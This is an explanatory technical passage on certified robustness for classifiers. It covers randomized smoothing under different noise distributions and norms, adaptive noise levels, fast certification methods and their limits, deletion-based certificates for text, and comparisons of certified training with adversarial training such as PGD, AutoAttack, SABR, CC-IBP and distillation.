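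Larger photographs tolerate more noise, because a viewer or a network can average neighbouring pixels. Cohen and colleagues prove that doubling an image's height and width can double the certified radius. The base classifier averages each block of four pixels, which halves the noise, so the builder can double σ without changing the votes. However, a change spread over the whole image also has twice the l2 size at the higher resolution, so the larger radius allows no more change per pixel than before.

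### Noise for other norms

The theorem gives an l2 ball because the noise is Gaussian. Other noise distributions give balls in other norms, and Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) worked out which distribution suits which norm in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*.

The clearest case is the l1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all input values. An l1 radius of 4 lets an attacker change four values across their whole range, or many values by a little. Suppose that the noise is uniform, so that every input value moves by a random amount between −λ and λ. The noisy copies then fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. If an attacker moves the input by δ, the cube moves with it, and the part of the new cube that lies outside the old one has a share of at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ). In the worst case, the base classifier gives a different label to exactly that part, so the share of A falls by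 at most the same amount. It stays above one half as long as

‖δ‖₁ < 2λ(p_A − ½).

The table compares this radius with those for Gaussian and Laplace noise. Laplace noise has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. All three noise distributions have a standard deviation of 0.5 per input value. The Gaussian radius is the same for l1 as for l2, because the l1 ball lies inside the l2 ball of the same radius.

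| Noise | Certified l1 radius | p_A = 0.7 | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | σΦ⁻¹(p_A) | 0.26 | 0.64 | 1.16 |
| Laplace, scale λ | −λ ln(2(1 − p_A)) | 0.18 | 0.57 | 1.38 |
| Uniform, −λ to λ | 2λ(p_A − ½) | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius when the vote is close and the smallest when it is nearly unanimous. This agrees with a theorem of Yang and colleagues about inputs that the smoothed classifier only just gets right. The best noise for these inputs has a density whose contours are shaped like a Wulff crystal, the form a crystal takes to minimise its surface energy. This shape is a cube for l1 and a sphere for l2.

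The theorem does not cover clear votes, so Yang and colleagues also tested the distributions on images. They trained a classifier for each of several noise levels and reported the best certified accuracy at each l1 radius.

| l1 radius | ImageNet, Laplace | ImageNet, uniform | CIFAR-10, Laplace | CIFAR-10, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 55% | 61% | 70% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 49% | 39% | 59% |
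| 2.0 | 26% | 42% | 16% | 43% |
| 4.0 | 14% | 25% | 3% | 18% |

Uniform noise performed best at every radius, and it also outperformed Gaussian noise. For l2, several other distributions with round contours did about as well as the Gaussian, but none did better.

Uniform noise in a cube works poorly for l-infinity. An attacker can change every input value at once, and each change shrinks the overlap between the old and new cubes by a small factor. On CIFAR-10, with the same noise as above, changing all 3,072 values by 2/255 leaves an overlap of less than one millionth. At p_A = 0.99, uniform noise certifies an l-infinity radius of about 0.1/255, while Gaussian noise, through the conversion R/√d, certifies 5.3/255. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* proves that the radius from uniform noise in a cube shrinks as 1/d, compared with 1/√d for Gaussian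 noise.

The Wulff crystal for l-infinity is a polytope so complex that sampling from it is hard. Yang and colleagues show that a sphere approximates it well in high dimensions, which leads back to Gaussian noise. They also extend the known limits on l-infinity smoothing to schemes that use a different noise distribution at every input. Their proof assumes two classes and a certifier that uses only the vote shares. A method that also measures other properties of the base classifier could do better, but the one they cite took about 100 times as long.

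Noise can also differ between the parts of an image. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, give each input value i its own standard deviation σ_i. Dividing every coordinate by its σ_i turns this into ordinary smoothing with σ = 1, so for two classes the guarantee covers every δ for which

√( Σ (δ_i/σ_i)² ) < Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The certified region is then a stretched ball. For an input with two values, σ₁ = 0.25, σ₂ = 1 and p_A = 0.99, the region reaches 0.58 in the first direction and 2.33 in the second. The largest ball that fits inside it has a radius of 0.58, because the smallest σ_i limits the radius.

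Such noise helps if the network can add less of it to the parts of the image that matter most and more to the parts that matter little. Hong and colleagues train networks to choose the noise and report relative gains in certified accuracy of up to 182.6% at large radii. However, their basic theorem assumes that the noise settings stay fixed while the attacker changes the input. If a network chooses the settings based on the image, an attacker can alter them too, so the guarantee needs a further argument, which Hong and colleagues supply separately.

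## Making noise-based certificates accurate and affordable

Randomized smoothing depends on a base classifier that stays accurate on noisy inputs. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, a 110-layer network trained only on clean photographs reached 8.4% certified accuracy at radius 0 under noise with σ = 0.5, which is worse than guessing among the ten classes. The same network trained on noisy copies reached 63.4%. Smoothing also requires a noise level that suits very different inputs, and each certificate takes thousands of passes through the network. Researchers have made progress on all of these problems, but some of the fastest new methods report a radius without proving it.

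### Base classifiers that cope with noise

Training on noisy copies teaches a network to label each copy correctly, but a large certified radius also requires nearly all copies of an image to get the same label. Consistency training, which Jeong and Shin introduced in 2020, adds a penalty for disagreement. Let p be the list of class probabilities that the network gives one noisy copy, and let p̄ be the average of these lists over several copies. In the form used by Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, the penalty is

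λ × (average of KL(p̄ ‖ p)) + η × H(p̄).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one copy's probabilities are from the average. The entropy, H, is low when the average strongly favours one class. λ and η set the weight of each term. Suppose there are two classes, and two noisy copies get "panda" probabilities of 90% and 50%. The average divergence is then 0.12 and the entropy is 0.61. If both copies got 90%, the divergence would be 0 and the entropy 0.33. Sun and colleagues chose this penalty because it is the fastest of the competitive training methods for smoothing.

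Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, study a classifier that takes a majority vote over random weights and noisy inputs. They prove an upper bound on its error on new data. Both the bound and the radius within which it holds depend on the spectral norms of the layers. Their training method penalises weight vectors that point in similar directions, because these tend to raise the norms.

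Denoised smoothing, which Salman and others proposed in 2020, leaves the classifier unchanged and places a denoiser in front of it:

f(x + noise) = classifier( denoiser(x + noise) )

The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. A poor denoiser can therefore shrink the certified radius without making the certificate invalid. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2023), Carlini, Tramèr and others used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing Gaussian noise, so they are already trained for this task, and the defence needs only one denoising step per noisy copy.

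Sun and colleagues measured this method with 10,000 samples per certificate. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, it reached 64.4% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5 and 52.4% at a radius of 1.0, compared with 46% and 37% for Cohen and colleagues in 2019. Part of the gain comes from larger networks. The denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier 305 million, while the ResNet-50 used in 2019 has about 25 million. Denoising does not help at every noise level. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, the method reached 19.3% at radius 1.0, below the 22% from 2019, and its smaller sample explains only about one point of the gap. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images improves the results. For large radii, Sun and colleagues consider a specially trained network from 2025 the state of the art.

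Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that discarding the noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure, and counting votes only among the rest, can produce false certificates. The share of discarded copies changes as the attacker moves the input, and the usual proof does not allow for that. A denoiser avoids this problem because it treats every noisy copy by the same rule, wherever the attacker moves the input.

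In one of their examples, the input is a single number and σ = 1. The filter keeps only noisy copies below −1, which the classifier labels 0, and above 1, which it labels 1. At the input −0.1, class 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, so the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the prediction changes at zero, only 0.1 away. Including the discarded copies in the total corrects this. Class 0 then has 18.4% of all copies and class 1 has 13.6%, and the formula gives ½ × (−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1, the exact distance. Khilji and colleagues also found label changes inside the uncorrected radii of AuditVotes, a published method with a confidence filter.

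### A different noise level for each input

Choosing the best σ separately for each image can invalidate the certificate, even though the noise level that gives the largest certified radius varies widely between images. The certificate compares the votes at x and x′ under the same noise, but a defence that adapts σ may use different noise at x′. For example, the classifier from the previous section returns B between −0.613 and 0.613 and A everywhere else. With σ = 1 at x = 0, A gets 54% of the votes and the certified radius is 0.1. If the defence switches to σ = 0.5 at x′ = 0.01, B gets 78% of the votes, so the prediction changes well inside the certified radius.

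For images, even a slight change in σ can change the base classifier's label. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an l2 distance of about 27.7, give or take 0.35, while noise with σ = 0.525 moves it by about 29.1. A base classifier could use this distance alone to distinguish the two noise levels about 97% of the time, and could give a different label under each. Súkeník and others found in 2022 that a proof covering such worst cases allows σ to vary only slightly.

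Sun and colleagues avoid the comparison by proving that σ does not change near the input. Suppose that σ is constant within a distance R_σ of x, and that the ordinary certificate for this σ has radius R_c. At any x′ closer than both distances, the defence uses the same noise as at x, so the ordinary certificate applies:

certified radius = min(R_σ, R_c)

To obtain R_σ, they treat the choice of noise as a second classification problem. For CIFAR-10, an estimator network sorts images into three classes, σ = 0.25, σ = 0.5 and σ = 1. They smooth the estimator with its own fixed noise and certify its answer in the usual way. If it chooses σ = 0.5 with a radius of 0.8, and the image classifier has a radius of 1.1 at that noise level, the final radius is 0.8. (Xia and colleagues used the name "dual randomized smoothing" for an unrelated method that splits each image in two.)

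Each of the two certificates may fail with probability α/2, so the chance that either fails is at most α. This stricter limit barely reduces the radius, which falls from 2.290 to 2.288 with 100,000 samples, σ = 1 and 99% of the votes.

To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues calculate each training image's radius R_i at every noise level and set target probabilities in proportion to exp(R_i). Radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 give targets of 14%, 71% and 14%, while radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give 32%, 36% and 32%. Training therefore penalises a wrong choice of noise level more heavily when it would greatly reduce the radius.

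The table gives their certified accuracy on ImageNet. Multiscale, an earlier method by Jeong and Shin, uses the largest noise level that yields a certificate. The fixed-noise rows use the diffusion denoiser with an unchanged classifier.

| Method | σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Fixed noise | 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
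| Multiscale | 0.5 or 1 | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | 0.5 or 1 | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Dual smoothing beats Multiscale at the three middle radii, but at every radius one of the fixed noise levels beats dual smoothing. A fixed σ is therefore the better choice for a single target radius. Adapting σ helps when one model must cover several radii, since fixed noise with σ = 0.5 certifies nothing at radius 2.0, and σ = 1 lowers clean accuracy by 18 points.

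On CIFAR-10, dual smoothing reached 45.3% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, against 39.2% for Multiscale, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 70.5% against 76.5%. Certifying one image took 22.6 seconds with dual smoothing and 14.1 with standard smoothing. Preparation can take far longer, as calculating the training targets for ImageNet took 42 hours on 128 graphics processors.

### Faster certificates and what they prove

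Smoothing is slow because it estimates the vote share from scratch for every input. One solution is to stop sampling once the answer is clear. An ordinary confidence bound requires a sample size fixed in advance, so stopping when the votes look favourable makes it invalid. Confidence sequences, which Voracek applied to smoothing in 2024, give bounds that hold at every sample size at once, so sampling can stop early without losing the guarantee.

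*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* compares this approach with its own much faster method. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5.

| Method | Training | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | without noise | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 9.8 |
| Ordinary sampling | with noise | 63.4% | 41.4% | 21.8% | 9.8 |
| Confidence sequences | with noise | 63.6% | 40.9% | 22.0% | 1.2 |
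| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | without noise | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% | 0.7 |

Confidence sequences were eight times faster than ordinary sampling on CIFAR-10, with almost the same certified accuracy. On ImageNet, they were five times faster.

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing replaces the noisy passes with a calculation. It runs the clean image through the network once and uses the network's slopes there to approximate how noise would spread the class scores. It then converts this spread into a Dirichlet distribution, draws 100,000 random lists of class probabilities from it, and counts how often the predicted class has the highest probability. These draws are fast because each list has only one number per class. From the count, the method calculates a lower bound and a radius as ordinary certification does.

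The speed-up is largest on small devices. On a data-centre processor, the time for an ImageNet photograph fell from 123.5 seconds to 10.8. With a compact CIFAR-10 network on a Raspberry Pi 4, an inexpensive single-board computer, it fell from 690.9 seconds to 1.4, a factor of 494.

The paper presents its certificates as formal guarantees, but the confidence bound covers only the draws from the Dirichlet distribution. The slopes describe a network well only for small changes, and noise with σ = 0.5 is large. A theorem in the paper limits the error of the Dirichlet step when the spread of the scores is small, but the radius calculation leaves this error out.

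The first and last rows of the table, both for networks trained without noise, suggest that the total error is very large. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.0 requires 97.7% of the noisy votes. Ordinary sampling, which measures the votes directly, found no correctly classified images with that share, while Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reported that 75.2% of images met this standard. The radii from Laplace-Bridged Smoothing are therefore estimates, and most of them in this experiment cannot be valid for the smoothed classifier.

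*RRISE* replaces the noisy passes with a second network, the surrogate, which looks at the clean image and predicts the vote shares. Its training targets come from ordinary sampling on the training images. A held-out calibration set then corrects for overconfidence. For each calibration image, one samples the votes, calculates a lower bound on the predicted class's share, and subtracts it from the surrogate's prediction. The offset δ is a value that covers this difference for a chosen portion of the images, about 75% in the main experiments. With q for the surrogate's top probability,

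radius = σΦ⁻¹(q − δ).

For example, σ = 0.25, q = 0.95 and δ = 0.03 give a radius of 0.35.

This radius has a proven guarantee, but a weaker one than that of Cohen and colleagues, whose failure limit α applies to each input separately, even one that an attacker has chosen. The RRISE guarantee holds on average over inputs from the same source as the calibration images, and the main experiments allow a failure rate of 25%. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who searches for inputs on which the surrogate overestimates the vote share.

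RRISE also certifies a different classifier from the one the user runs. A positive radius means that the smoothed classifier's prediction is stable throughout the ball and matches the surrogate's at the centre. But the user receives the surrogate's predictions, which may change elsewhere in the ball. The user could instead take predictions from the smoothed classifier, but this would require some noisy passes.

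At the same 25% failure rate, RRISE certified almost as many images as ordinary sampling (70.3% against 70.9% on CIFAR-10, and 27.4% against 28.0% on TinyImageNet), with one pass instead of 10,000. Because the training targets need so much sampling, the method saves computation only after about 50,000 to 100,000 certificates. It is therefore better suited to monitoring many ordinary inputs than to defending against an expected attack.

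### The dimension limit in practice

Better base classifiers and faster sampling do not remove the dimension limit on l-infinity certificates that Blum, Yang and their colleagues described in 2020. Certifying an l-infinity radius of ε with Gaussian noise still requires an l2 radius of ε√d, where d is the input dimension, so how much the limit matters depends on ε.

For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the required l2 radius is 0.43. The denoised classifier Sun and colleagues tested with σ = 0.25 reached 57.0% certified accuracy at the slightly larger radius of 0.5, not far below the 64.4% of De Palma's deterministic method at 2/255. At ε = 8/255, the required radius is 1.74. The best certified accuracy Sun and colleagues list at radius 1.75 is 8.8%, compared with 40.4% for SortNet at 8/255.

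One way round the limit is to measure the votes under a second noise distribution, which rules out some of the base classifiers that an ordinary certificate has to allow for. In the earlier example with a single-number input, the worst case at σ = 1 was a linear classifier with the same vote share as the real one. That linear classifier would give A 58% of the votes at σ = 0.5, but the real one gives A only 22%. A certificate that uses both measurements can exclude this worst case and prove a larger radius, but it needs more samples and a harder calculation.

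Photographs vary mainly along a limited number of directions, so projecting each noisy image onto those directions before classifying it can also help. Khilji and colleagues point out that the ordinary certificate remains valid if the projection is fixed and applied after the noise. Only the part of the attacker's change that remains after the projection counts towards the radius, so changes in the removed directions can be of any size.

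The certified region then becomes much larger, but the largest l-infinity ball inside it may not grow much. For example, the retained directions may include overall brightness. If an attacker then raises all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the projection preserves the whole change, which has an l2 norm of 1.74.

### Certificates for text

Gaussian noise does not work for text, which consists of separate symbols and can change in length. The usual measure of change is edit distance, the fewest tokens (words or pieces of words) one must delete, insert or replace to turn one text into another. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) smooths a text classifier by deleting tokens at random and taking a majority vote over its predictions on the shortened texts.

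Random deletion protects against all three kinds of edit. Suppose that the defence deletes each token independently with probability ψ and that an attacker replaces r tokens. With probability ψʳ, the defence deletes all the replaced tokens, and the shortened text is the same as it would have been without the attack. The attack can therefore lower the vote share of class A by at most 1 − ψʳ, and A keeps its majority if

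p_A − (1 − ψʳ) > ½.

At a fixed deletion rate, insertions and deletions do less damage than replacements, so the rule for replacements also covers them. For p_A = 0.99, this rule certifies no edits at ψ = 0.5, 6 at ψ = 0.9 and 13 at ψ = 0.95.

Useful certificates thus require the defence to delete most of the text. A review of 200 tokens still has about 20 left at ψ = 0.9, but a review of 30 tokens has only three. Huang and colleagues therefore let the rate depend on the length L:

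ψ = max( ψ_min, 1 − k/L )

In texts above a certain length, this rule leaves k tokens on average. With ψ_min = 0.9 and k = 20, the rate for a 1,000-token article is 0.98. If p_A is again 0.99, the certificate covers 33 replacements instead of 6.

Insertions and deletions change the length L and therefore the rate ψ, which raises the same difficulty as a varying σ. The difficulty is manageable here because ψ depends only on L, and r edits can produce only a few lengths. The certification algorithm increases r step by step and checks every combination of deletions, insertions and replacements. For each combination, it calculates the lowest possible vote share of the predicted class and the highest possible share of the runner-up under the new rate, and it stops when the two shares could be equal.

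Huang and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, with four tasks that included spam detection and rating reviews. Compared with deletion at a fixed rate and with random masking, the mean certified radius rose by more than 50% on average, while clean accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. The median number of texts inside the certified region rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude, which is equivalent to only about five more edits for a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, because each further replacement multiplies the number of possible texts by about a million.

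Earlier certificates for text often covered only word replacements. A method based on Lipschitz constants covers edit distance without smoothing, but Huang and colleagues report that it works only for convolutional classifiers and gives much smaller guarantees. They also acknowledge that edit distance is a rough substitute for meaning. Inserting "not" can reverse a review's meaning with a single edit, and a certificate that covers this edit keeps the original label even though it is now wrong. A paraphrase may also lie far outside the certified region.

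Deletion smoothing needs only the base classifier's answers, so it could work with a large language model that sorts texts into fixed classes, such as a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. With the 4,000 samples that Huang and colleagues used, each certificate would require 4,000 passes through the model. The method does not extend directly to a chatbot's free-form replies, because a majority vote needs a fixed list of answers and two replies can be worded differently but mean the same thing.

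## Certified training compared with adversarial training

Adversarial training approximates the worst loss in the perturbation ball with a lower bound, while certified training uses an upper bound, and this difference leads to different networks.

### The PGD step

PGD starts at the input, or at a random point near it, and repeats one step:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + η × sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

The gradient ∇L contains the slope of the loss with respect to each input value. For an l-infinity ball, the attack uses only the signs of these slopes and moves every value by the step size η in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then clips each value to within ε of its original. For an l2 ball, the attack moves the input a distance η along the gradient, and Π scales the total change down to length ε if it is longer.

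The attack that made the classifier label the panda a "gibbon" takes a single step of size η = ε. For adversarial training, De Palma uses ten steps of size 0.25ε, which is enough to cross the ball of radius ε from one side to the other.

The two-neuron network from the section on bound propagation shows how PGD works. Near the input (1, 0.5), its margin is 2x₂, so the loss rises as x₂ falls and does not depend on x₁. With ε = 0.45 and η = 0.1125, PGD lowers x₂ from 0.5 to 0.05 in four steps. A fifth step would take the point outside the ball, so the projection would return x₂ to 0.05.

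| How the loss is computed at ε = 0.45 | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed input | 1 | 0.31 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| True worst case | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Linear bound | −0.1 | 0.74 |
| IBP | −0.8 | 1.17 |

PGD finds the true worst case here because the loss rises steadily to the edge of the ball. In a deep network, PGD may stop at a lower peak, and training then doesn't address the higher one.

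Some fast adversarial training methods save time by attacking with a single step. The network may suddenly learn to resist that step while a longer attack still defeats it almost every time, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. The failure does not show in the training loss, which measures only the single-step attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that a fast method for CIFAR-10 failed this way in half of its runs, but in none of four runs with a guard that monitors training.

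IBP makes the opposite error and overestimates the worst-case loss. A loss below 0.69 would prove the network stable, but in the example the IBP loss is 1.17, far above that level, even though the network gives the right answer everywhere in the ball. Training on this loss therefore pushes strongly to change a network that is already stable, which lowers clean accuracy in larger networks.

### Testing with AutoAttack

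A network that has trained against PGD may resist PGD better than it resists other attacks. Researchers therefore usually test with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled in 2020. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly and all four attacks fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size
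- Auto-PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, aimed at particular wrong classes
- Fast Adaptive Boundary, which looks for the smallest change that reaches another class
- Square Attack, which changes random squares of the image and needs only the network's scores, not its slopes

The second loss, the difference of logits ratio, addresses a numerical weakness of cross-entropy. If the true class's score leads by 200, the slope of the cross-entropy loss is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so PGD cannot move the input. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large number can produce such a lead without making the network more stable. The second loss divides the lead by another difference between scores, so the multiplication doesn't change the ratio.

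AutoAttack's fixed settings make results comparable and prevent a researcher from choosing a weak attack by accident, but they also mean AutoAttack cannot adapt to an unusual defence.

### A teacher and a student with the same architecture

De Palma compared certified and adversarial training on the same seven-layer network, CNN-7. He trained a "teacher" with PGD, then used a certified method to train a "student" that also learned from the teacher. The students come from the same experiments as his results in the section on bound propagation.

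| CIFAR-10 | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | adversarial (teacher) | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | certified (student) | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | adversarial (teacher) | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | certified (student) | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

The teachers have higher clean accuracy and higher AutoAttack accuracy, the two measures that need no proof. At 2/255, the student is 6.7 points lower on clean accuracy and 2.6 points lower on AutoAttack accuracy. At 8/255, it is 23 points lower on clean accuracy but only 4.8 points lower on AutoAttack accuracy. However, most of the student's apparent robustness is provable, while almost none of the teacher's is.

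The teachers' low certified accuracy does not prove that adversarial examples exist, because De Palma gave the complete verifier at most 600 seconds per image. Verifying the teachers took so long that De Palma used only the first 500 test images. At 2/255, the verifier proved the teacher's prediction stable on six of them. The teacher still classified 73% of the full test set correctly under AutoAttack, so for about 72% of images it is unknown whether an adversarial example exists. For the student, the gap between accuracy under AutoAttack and certified accuracy is about six points.

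Melis and colleagues had the same difficulty with their own adversarially trained teachers. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, a leading verifier could not prove stability for any of the first ten images in any of five settings. One of these teachers, an MNIST network, withstood AutoAttack on 99% of images at ε = 0.1, so its lack of certificates is very weak evidence about its actual stability.

The sample of 500 images is adequate for CIFAR-10, where the students reached 64.6% and 35.5% on the full test set. It is misleading for ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, because the student's certified accuracy was 5.6% on the first 500 images but 14.0% on the full set.

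Some adversarially trained networks are easier to verify. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, De Palma's teacher reached 17.4% certified accuracy on the first 500 images, against 32.6% for the student. This teacher had the strongest l1 penalty, five times that of the CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255 and ten times that of the two teachers with no certified images. The penalty simplifies the network by pushing small weights to zero, which may explain part of the difference between the teachers, although their images and radii differed too.

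### Losses that mix attacks and bounds

A loss between the attacked loss and the IBP loss may be closer to the true worst-case loss than either. Three common methods build such a loss with a mixing weight α between 0 and 1.

SABR, which Müller and others introduced in 2022, applies IBP to a small box instead of the whole ball. It runs an attack, places a box of radius αε at or near the point found, and shifts the box if necessary so that it stays inside the ball. Intervals that start narrower stay narrower as they pass through the network. The method assumes that the worst input is near the point the attack found, and the box may miss that input if the assumption is wrong.

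CC-IBP mixes the margins before computing the loss, and MTL-IBP mixes the losses themselves:

CC-IBP loss = L( (1 − α) × attacked margin + α × IBP margin )

MTL-IBP loss = (1 − α) × attacked loss + α × IBP loss

In the two-neuron example with α = 0.1, SABR puts a box of radius 0.045 around the point (1, 0.095). The point PGD finds, (1, 0.05), lies on the edge of this box. IBP then gives a lower bound of 0.01 on the margin, compared with −0.8 for the whole ball. The table shows the resulting losses.

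| α | SABR | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.644 |
| 0.1 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.697 |
| 0.5 | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.908 |
| 1 | 1.171 | 1.171 | 1.171 |

All three losses equal the attacked loss at α = 0, rise continuously with α, and equal the IBP loss at α = 1. De Palma and others call such losses expressive. SABR and CC-IBP agree here only because the margin is linear near the attacked point. They generally differ in a deep network.

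A mixed loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a value under 0.69 does not prove stability. A verifier has to provide the proof after training, usually by branch and bound. The mixed loss only has to produce a network that this verifier can handle.

The best weight α depends strongly on the radius. On CIFAR-10, De Palma uses α = 0.01 for SABR and CC-IBP and 0.004 for MTL-IBP at radius 2/255, but values between 0.5 and 0.7 at 8/255. Even a weight of 0.004 can matter, because IBP's lower bounds on the margins can be extremely negative in a deep network. A bound of −500 gives a loss of about 500, and 0.4% of that is 2, which is more than a typical loss on adversarial examples.

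These weights do not fully describe the training, because at 2/255 De Palma's attack searches a ball 2.1 times as large as the one he certifies. The attacked loss can therefore exceed the worst-case loss in the smaller ball.

The table sets De Palma's averages over several runs beside the best published results for IBP alone.

| Training loss | CIFAR-10 at 2/255, clean | certified | CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean | certified | TinyImageNet at 1/255, clean | certified |
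|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 68.1% | 56.2% | 48.9% | 35.0% | 26.8% | 19.8% |
| SABR | 79.4% | 63.5% | 52.3% | 35.2% | 41.1% | 26.5% |
| CC-IBP | 79.8% | 63.5% | 54.1% | 34.9% | 41.3% | 26.5% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 63.2% | 54.2% | 35.1% | 41.2% | 26.4% |

At the small radii, mixing an attack into certified training raises clean accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points and certified accuracy by about seven. At a radius of 8/255, it raises clean accuracy by three to five points and leaves certified accuracy almost unchanged.

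The three mixed losses differ from one another by less than careful tuning can change their results. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* describes an automatic search for the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy, with 300 training trials for each method on each benchmark. The search raised SABR's clean and certified accuracy by more than one point each on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and raised the clean accuracy of the older CROWN-IBP by nearly six points. At small radii, SABR was better for high clean accuracy, while MTL-IBP reached slightly higher certified accuracy. At 8/255, IBP remained competitive mainly where clean accuracy mattered more.

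Most published figures are also somewhat too high, because researchers commonly choose their settings on the test set, as De Palma did. When De Palma instead chose settings on a validation set of one fifth of the training images, every method did worse on the test set. Training on fewer images may account for part of this drop.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Distillation trains a student network to imitate a teacher. Adversarially trained networks are useful teachers for certified training because they are more accurate than certified networks, and certifying the student does not require a proof about the teacher.

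De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a second term to the CC-IBP loss. This term compares the student's features, the neuron values just before the last layer, with the teacher's features for the unperturbed image. IBP gives a range from l to u for each student feature, so if the teacher's value is t, the largest possible squared difference is

max( (l − t)², (u − t)² ).

For example, if the range is 0.2 to 0.8 and the teacher value is 0.3, the largest squared difference is 0.25. As in CC-IBP, the method uses α to shrink this range towards the value at the attacked input.

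On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, distillation raised average clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6%, AutoAttack accuracy from 69.0% to 70.6%, and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rose by 2.6 points and certified accuracy by 1.2. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by one point, but the change in certified accuracy was within the variation between runs.

Melis and colleagues distil the class probabilities instead of the features. Their method, AD-CERT, uses the loss

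(1 − α) × KL( teacher at x ‖ student at the attacked input ) + α × IBP loss.

In ordinary adversarial training, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. With distillation, the teacher's output gives the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns two classes probabilities of 90% and 10%, the distillation term is lowest when the student's scores for those classes differ by ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2.

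A student model distilled from an adversarially trained teacher must be trained on attacked inputs to gain any robustness. Melis and colleagues removed the interval bound propagation (IBP) term and trained a student to match such a teacher only on unperturbed images. The student's accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 8/255 was 0.5%, against 42.5% for the teacher. Training on attacked inputs raised the student's accuracy to 41.6%.

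AD-CERT reached 65.1% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 35.8% at 8/255, slightly above the published results of CC-Dist, but its clean accuracy was lower (79.2% against 81.6% at 2/255). Melis and colleagues also ran both methods with the same teacher and settings, and AD-CERT led by 5.4 points of certified accuracy at 2/255. However, the shared settings were AD-CERT's, and CC-Dist scored 59.8%, nearly five points below De Palma's own result. Most of the lead therefore probably comes from the teacher and settings, and the published results suggest an advantage of about half a point.

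Distillation also adds to the computation. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma's teacher network took 37 minutes to train and the student took 4.5 hours. Verifying the student on the whole test set would take about 30 hours, compared with 20 hours for a network trained with CC-IBP alone.

### Attacking the smoothed classifier

With randomized smoothing, adversarial training can raise certified accuracy without making the network harder to verify, because the certificate depends only on the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input. Salman and others used this approach in their 2019 method, SmoothAdv.

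The method attacks the smoothed classifier instead of the base classifier. A majority vote has no useful slope, so SmoothAdv replaces it with the average probability of the true class over several noisy copies, and uses PGD to find

the δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε that maximises −ln( average of p_y(x + δ + noise) ).

The base classifier then trains on noisy copies of x + δ. The loss averages the true class's probability over the copies before taking the logarithm. If two copies give probabilities of 90% and 10%, the average is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Averaging the two separate losses would give 1.20, mostly because of the second copy, although one bad copy has little effect on a vote over thousands of copies. All the copies share the same δ because an attacker has to choose the perturbation before the defence draws its noise.

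At worst, a weak attack during training leaves the vote shares, and so the certified radii, smaller than they could have been, but it cannot invalidate the final certificate. SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy from Cohen and colleagues' 37% to 45% on ImageNet at an l2 radius of 1.0, and from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5.

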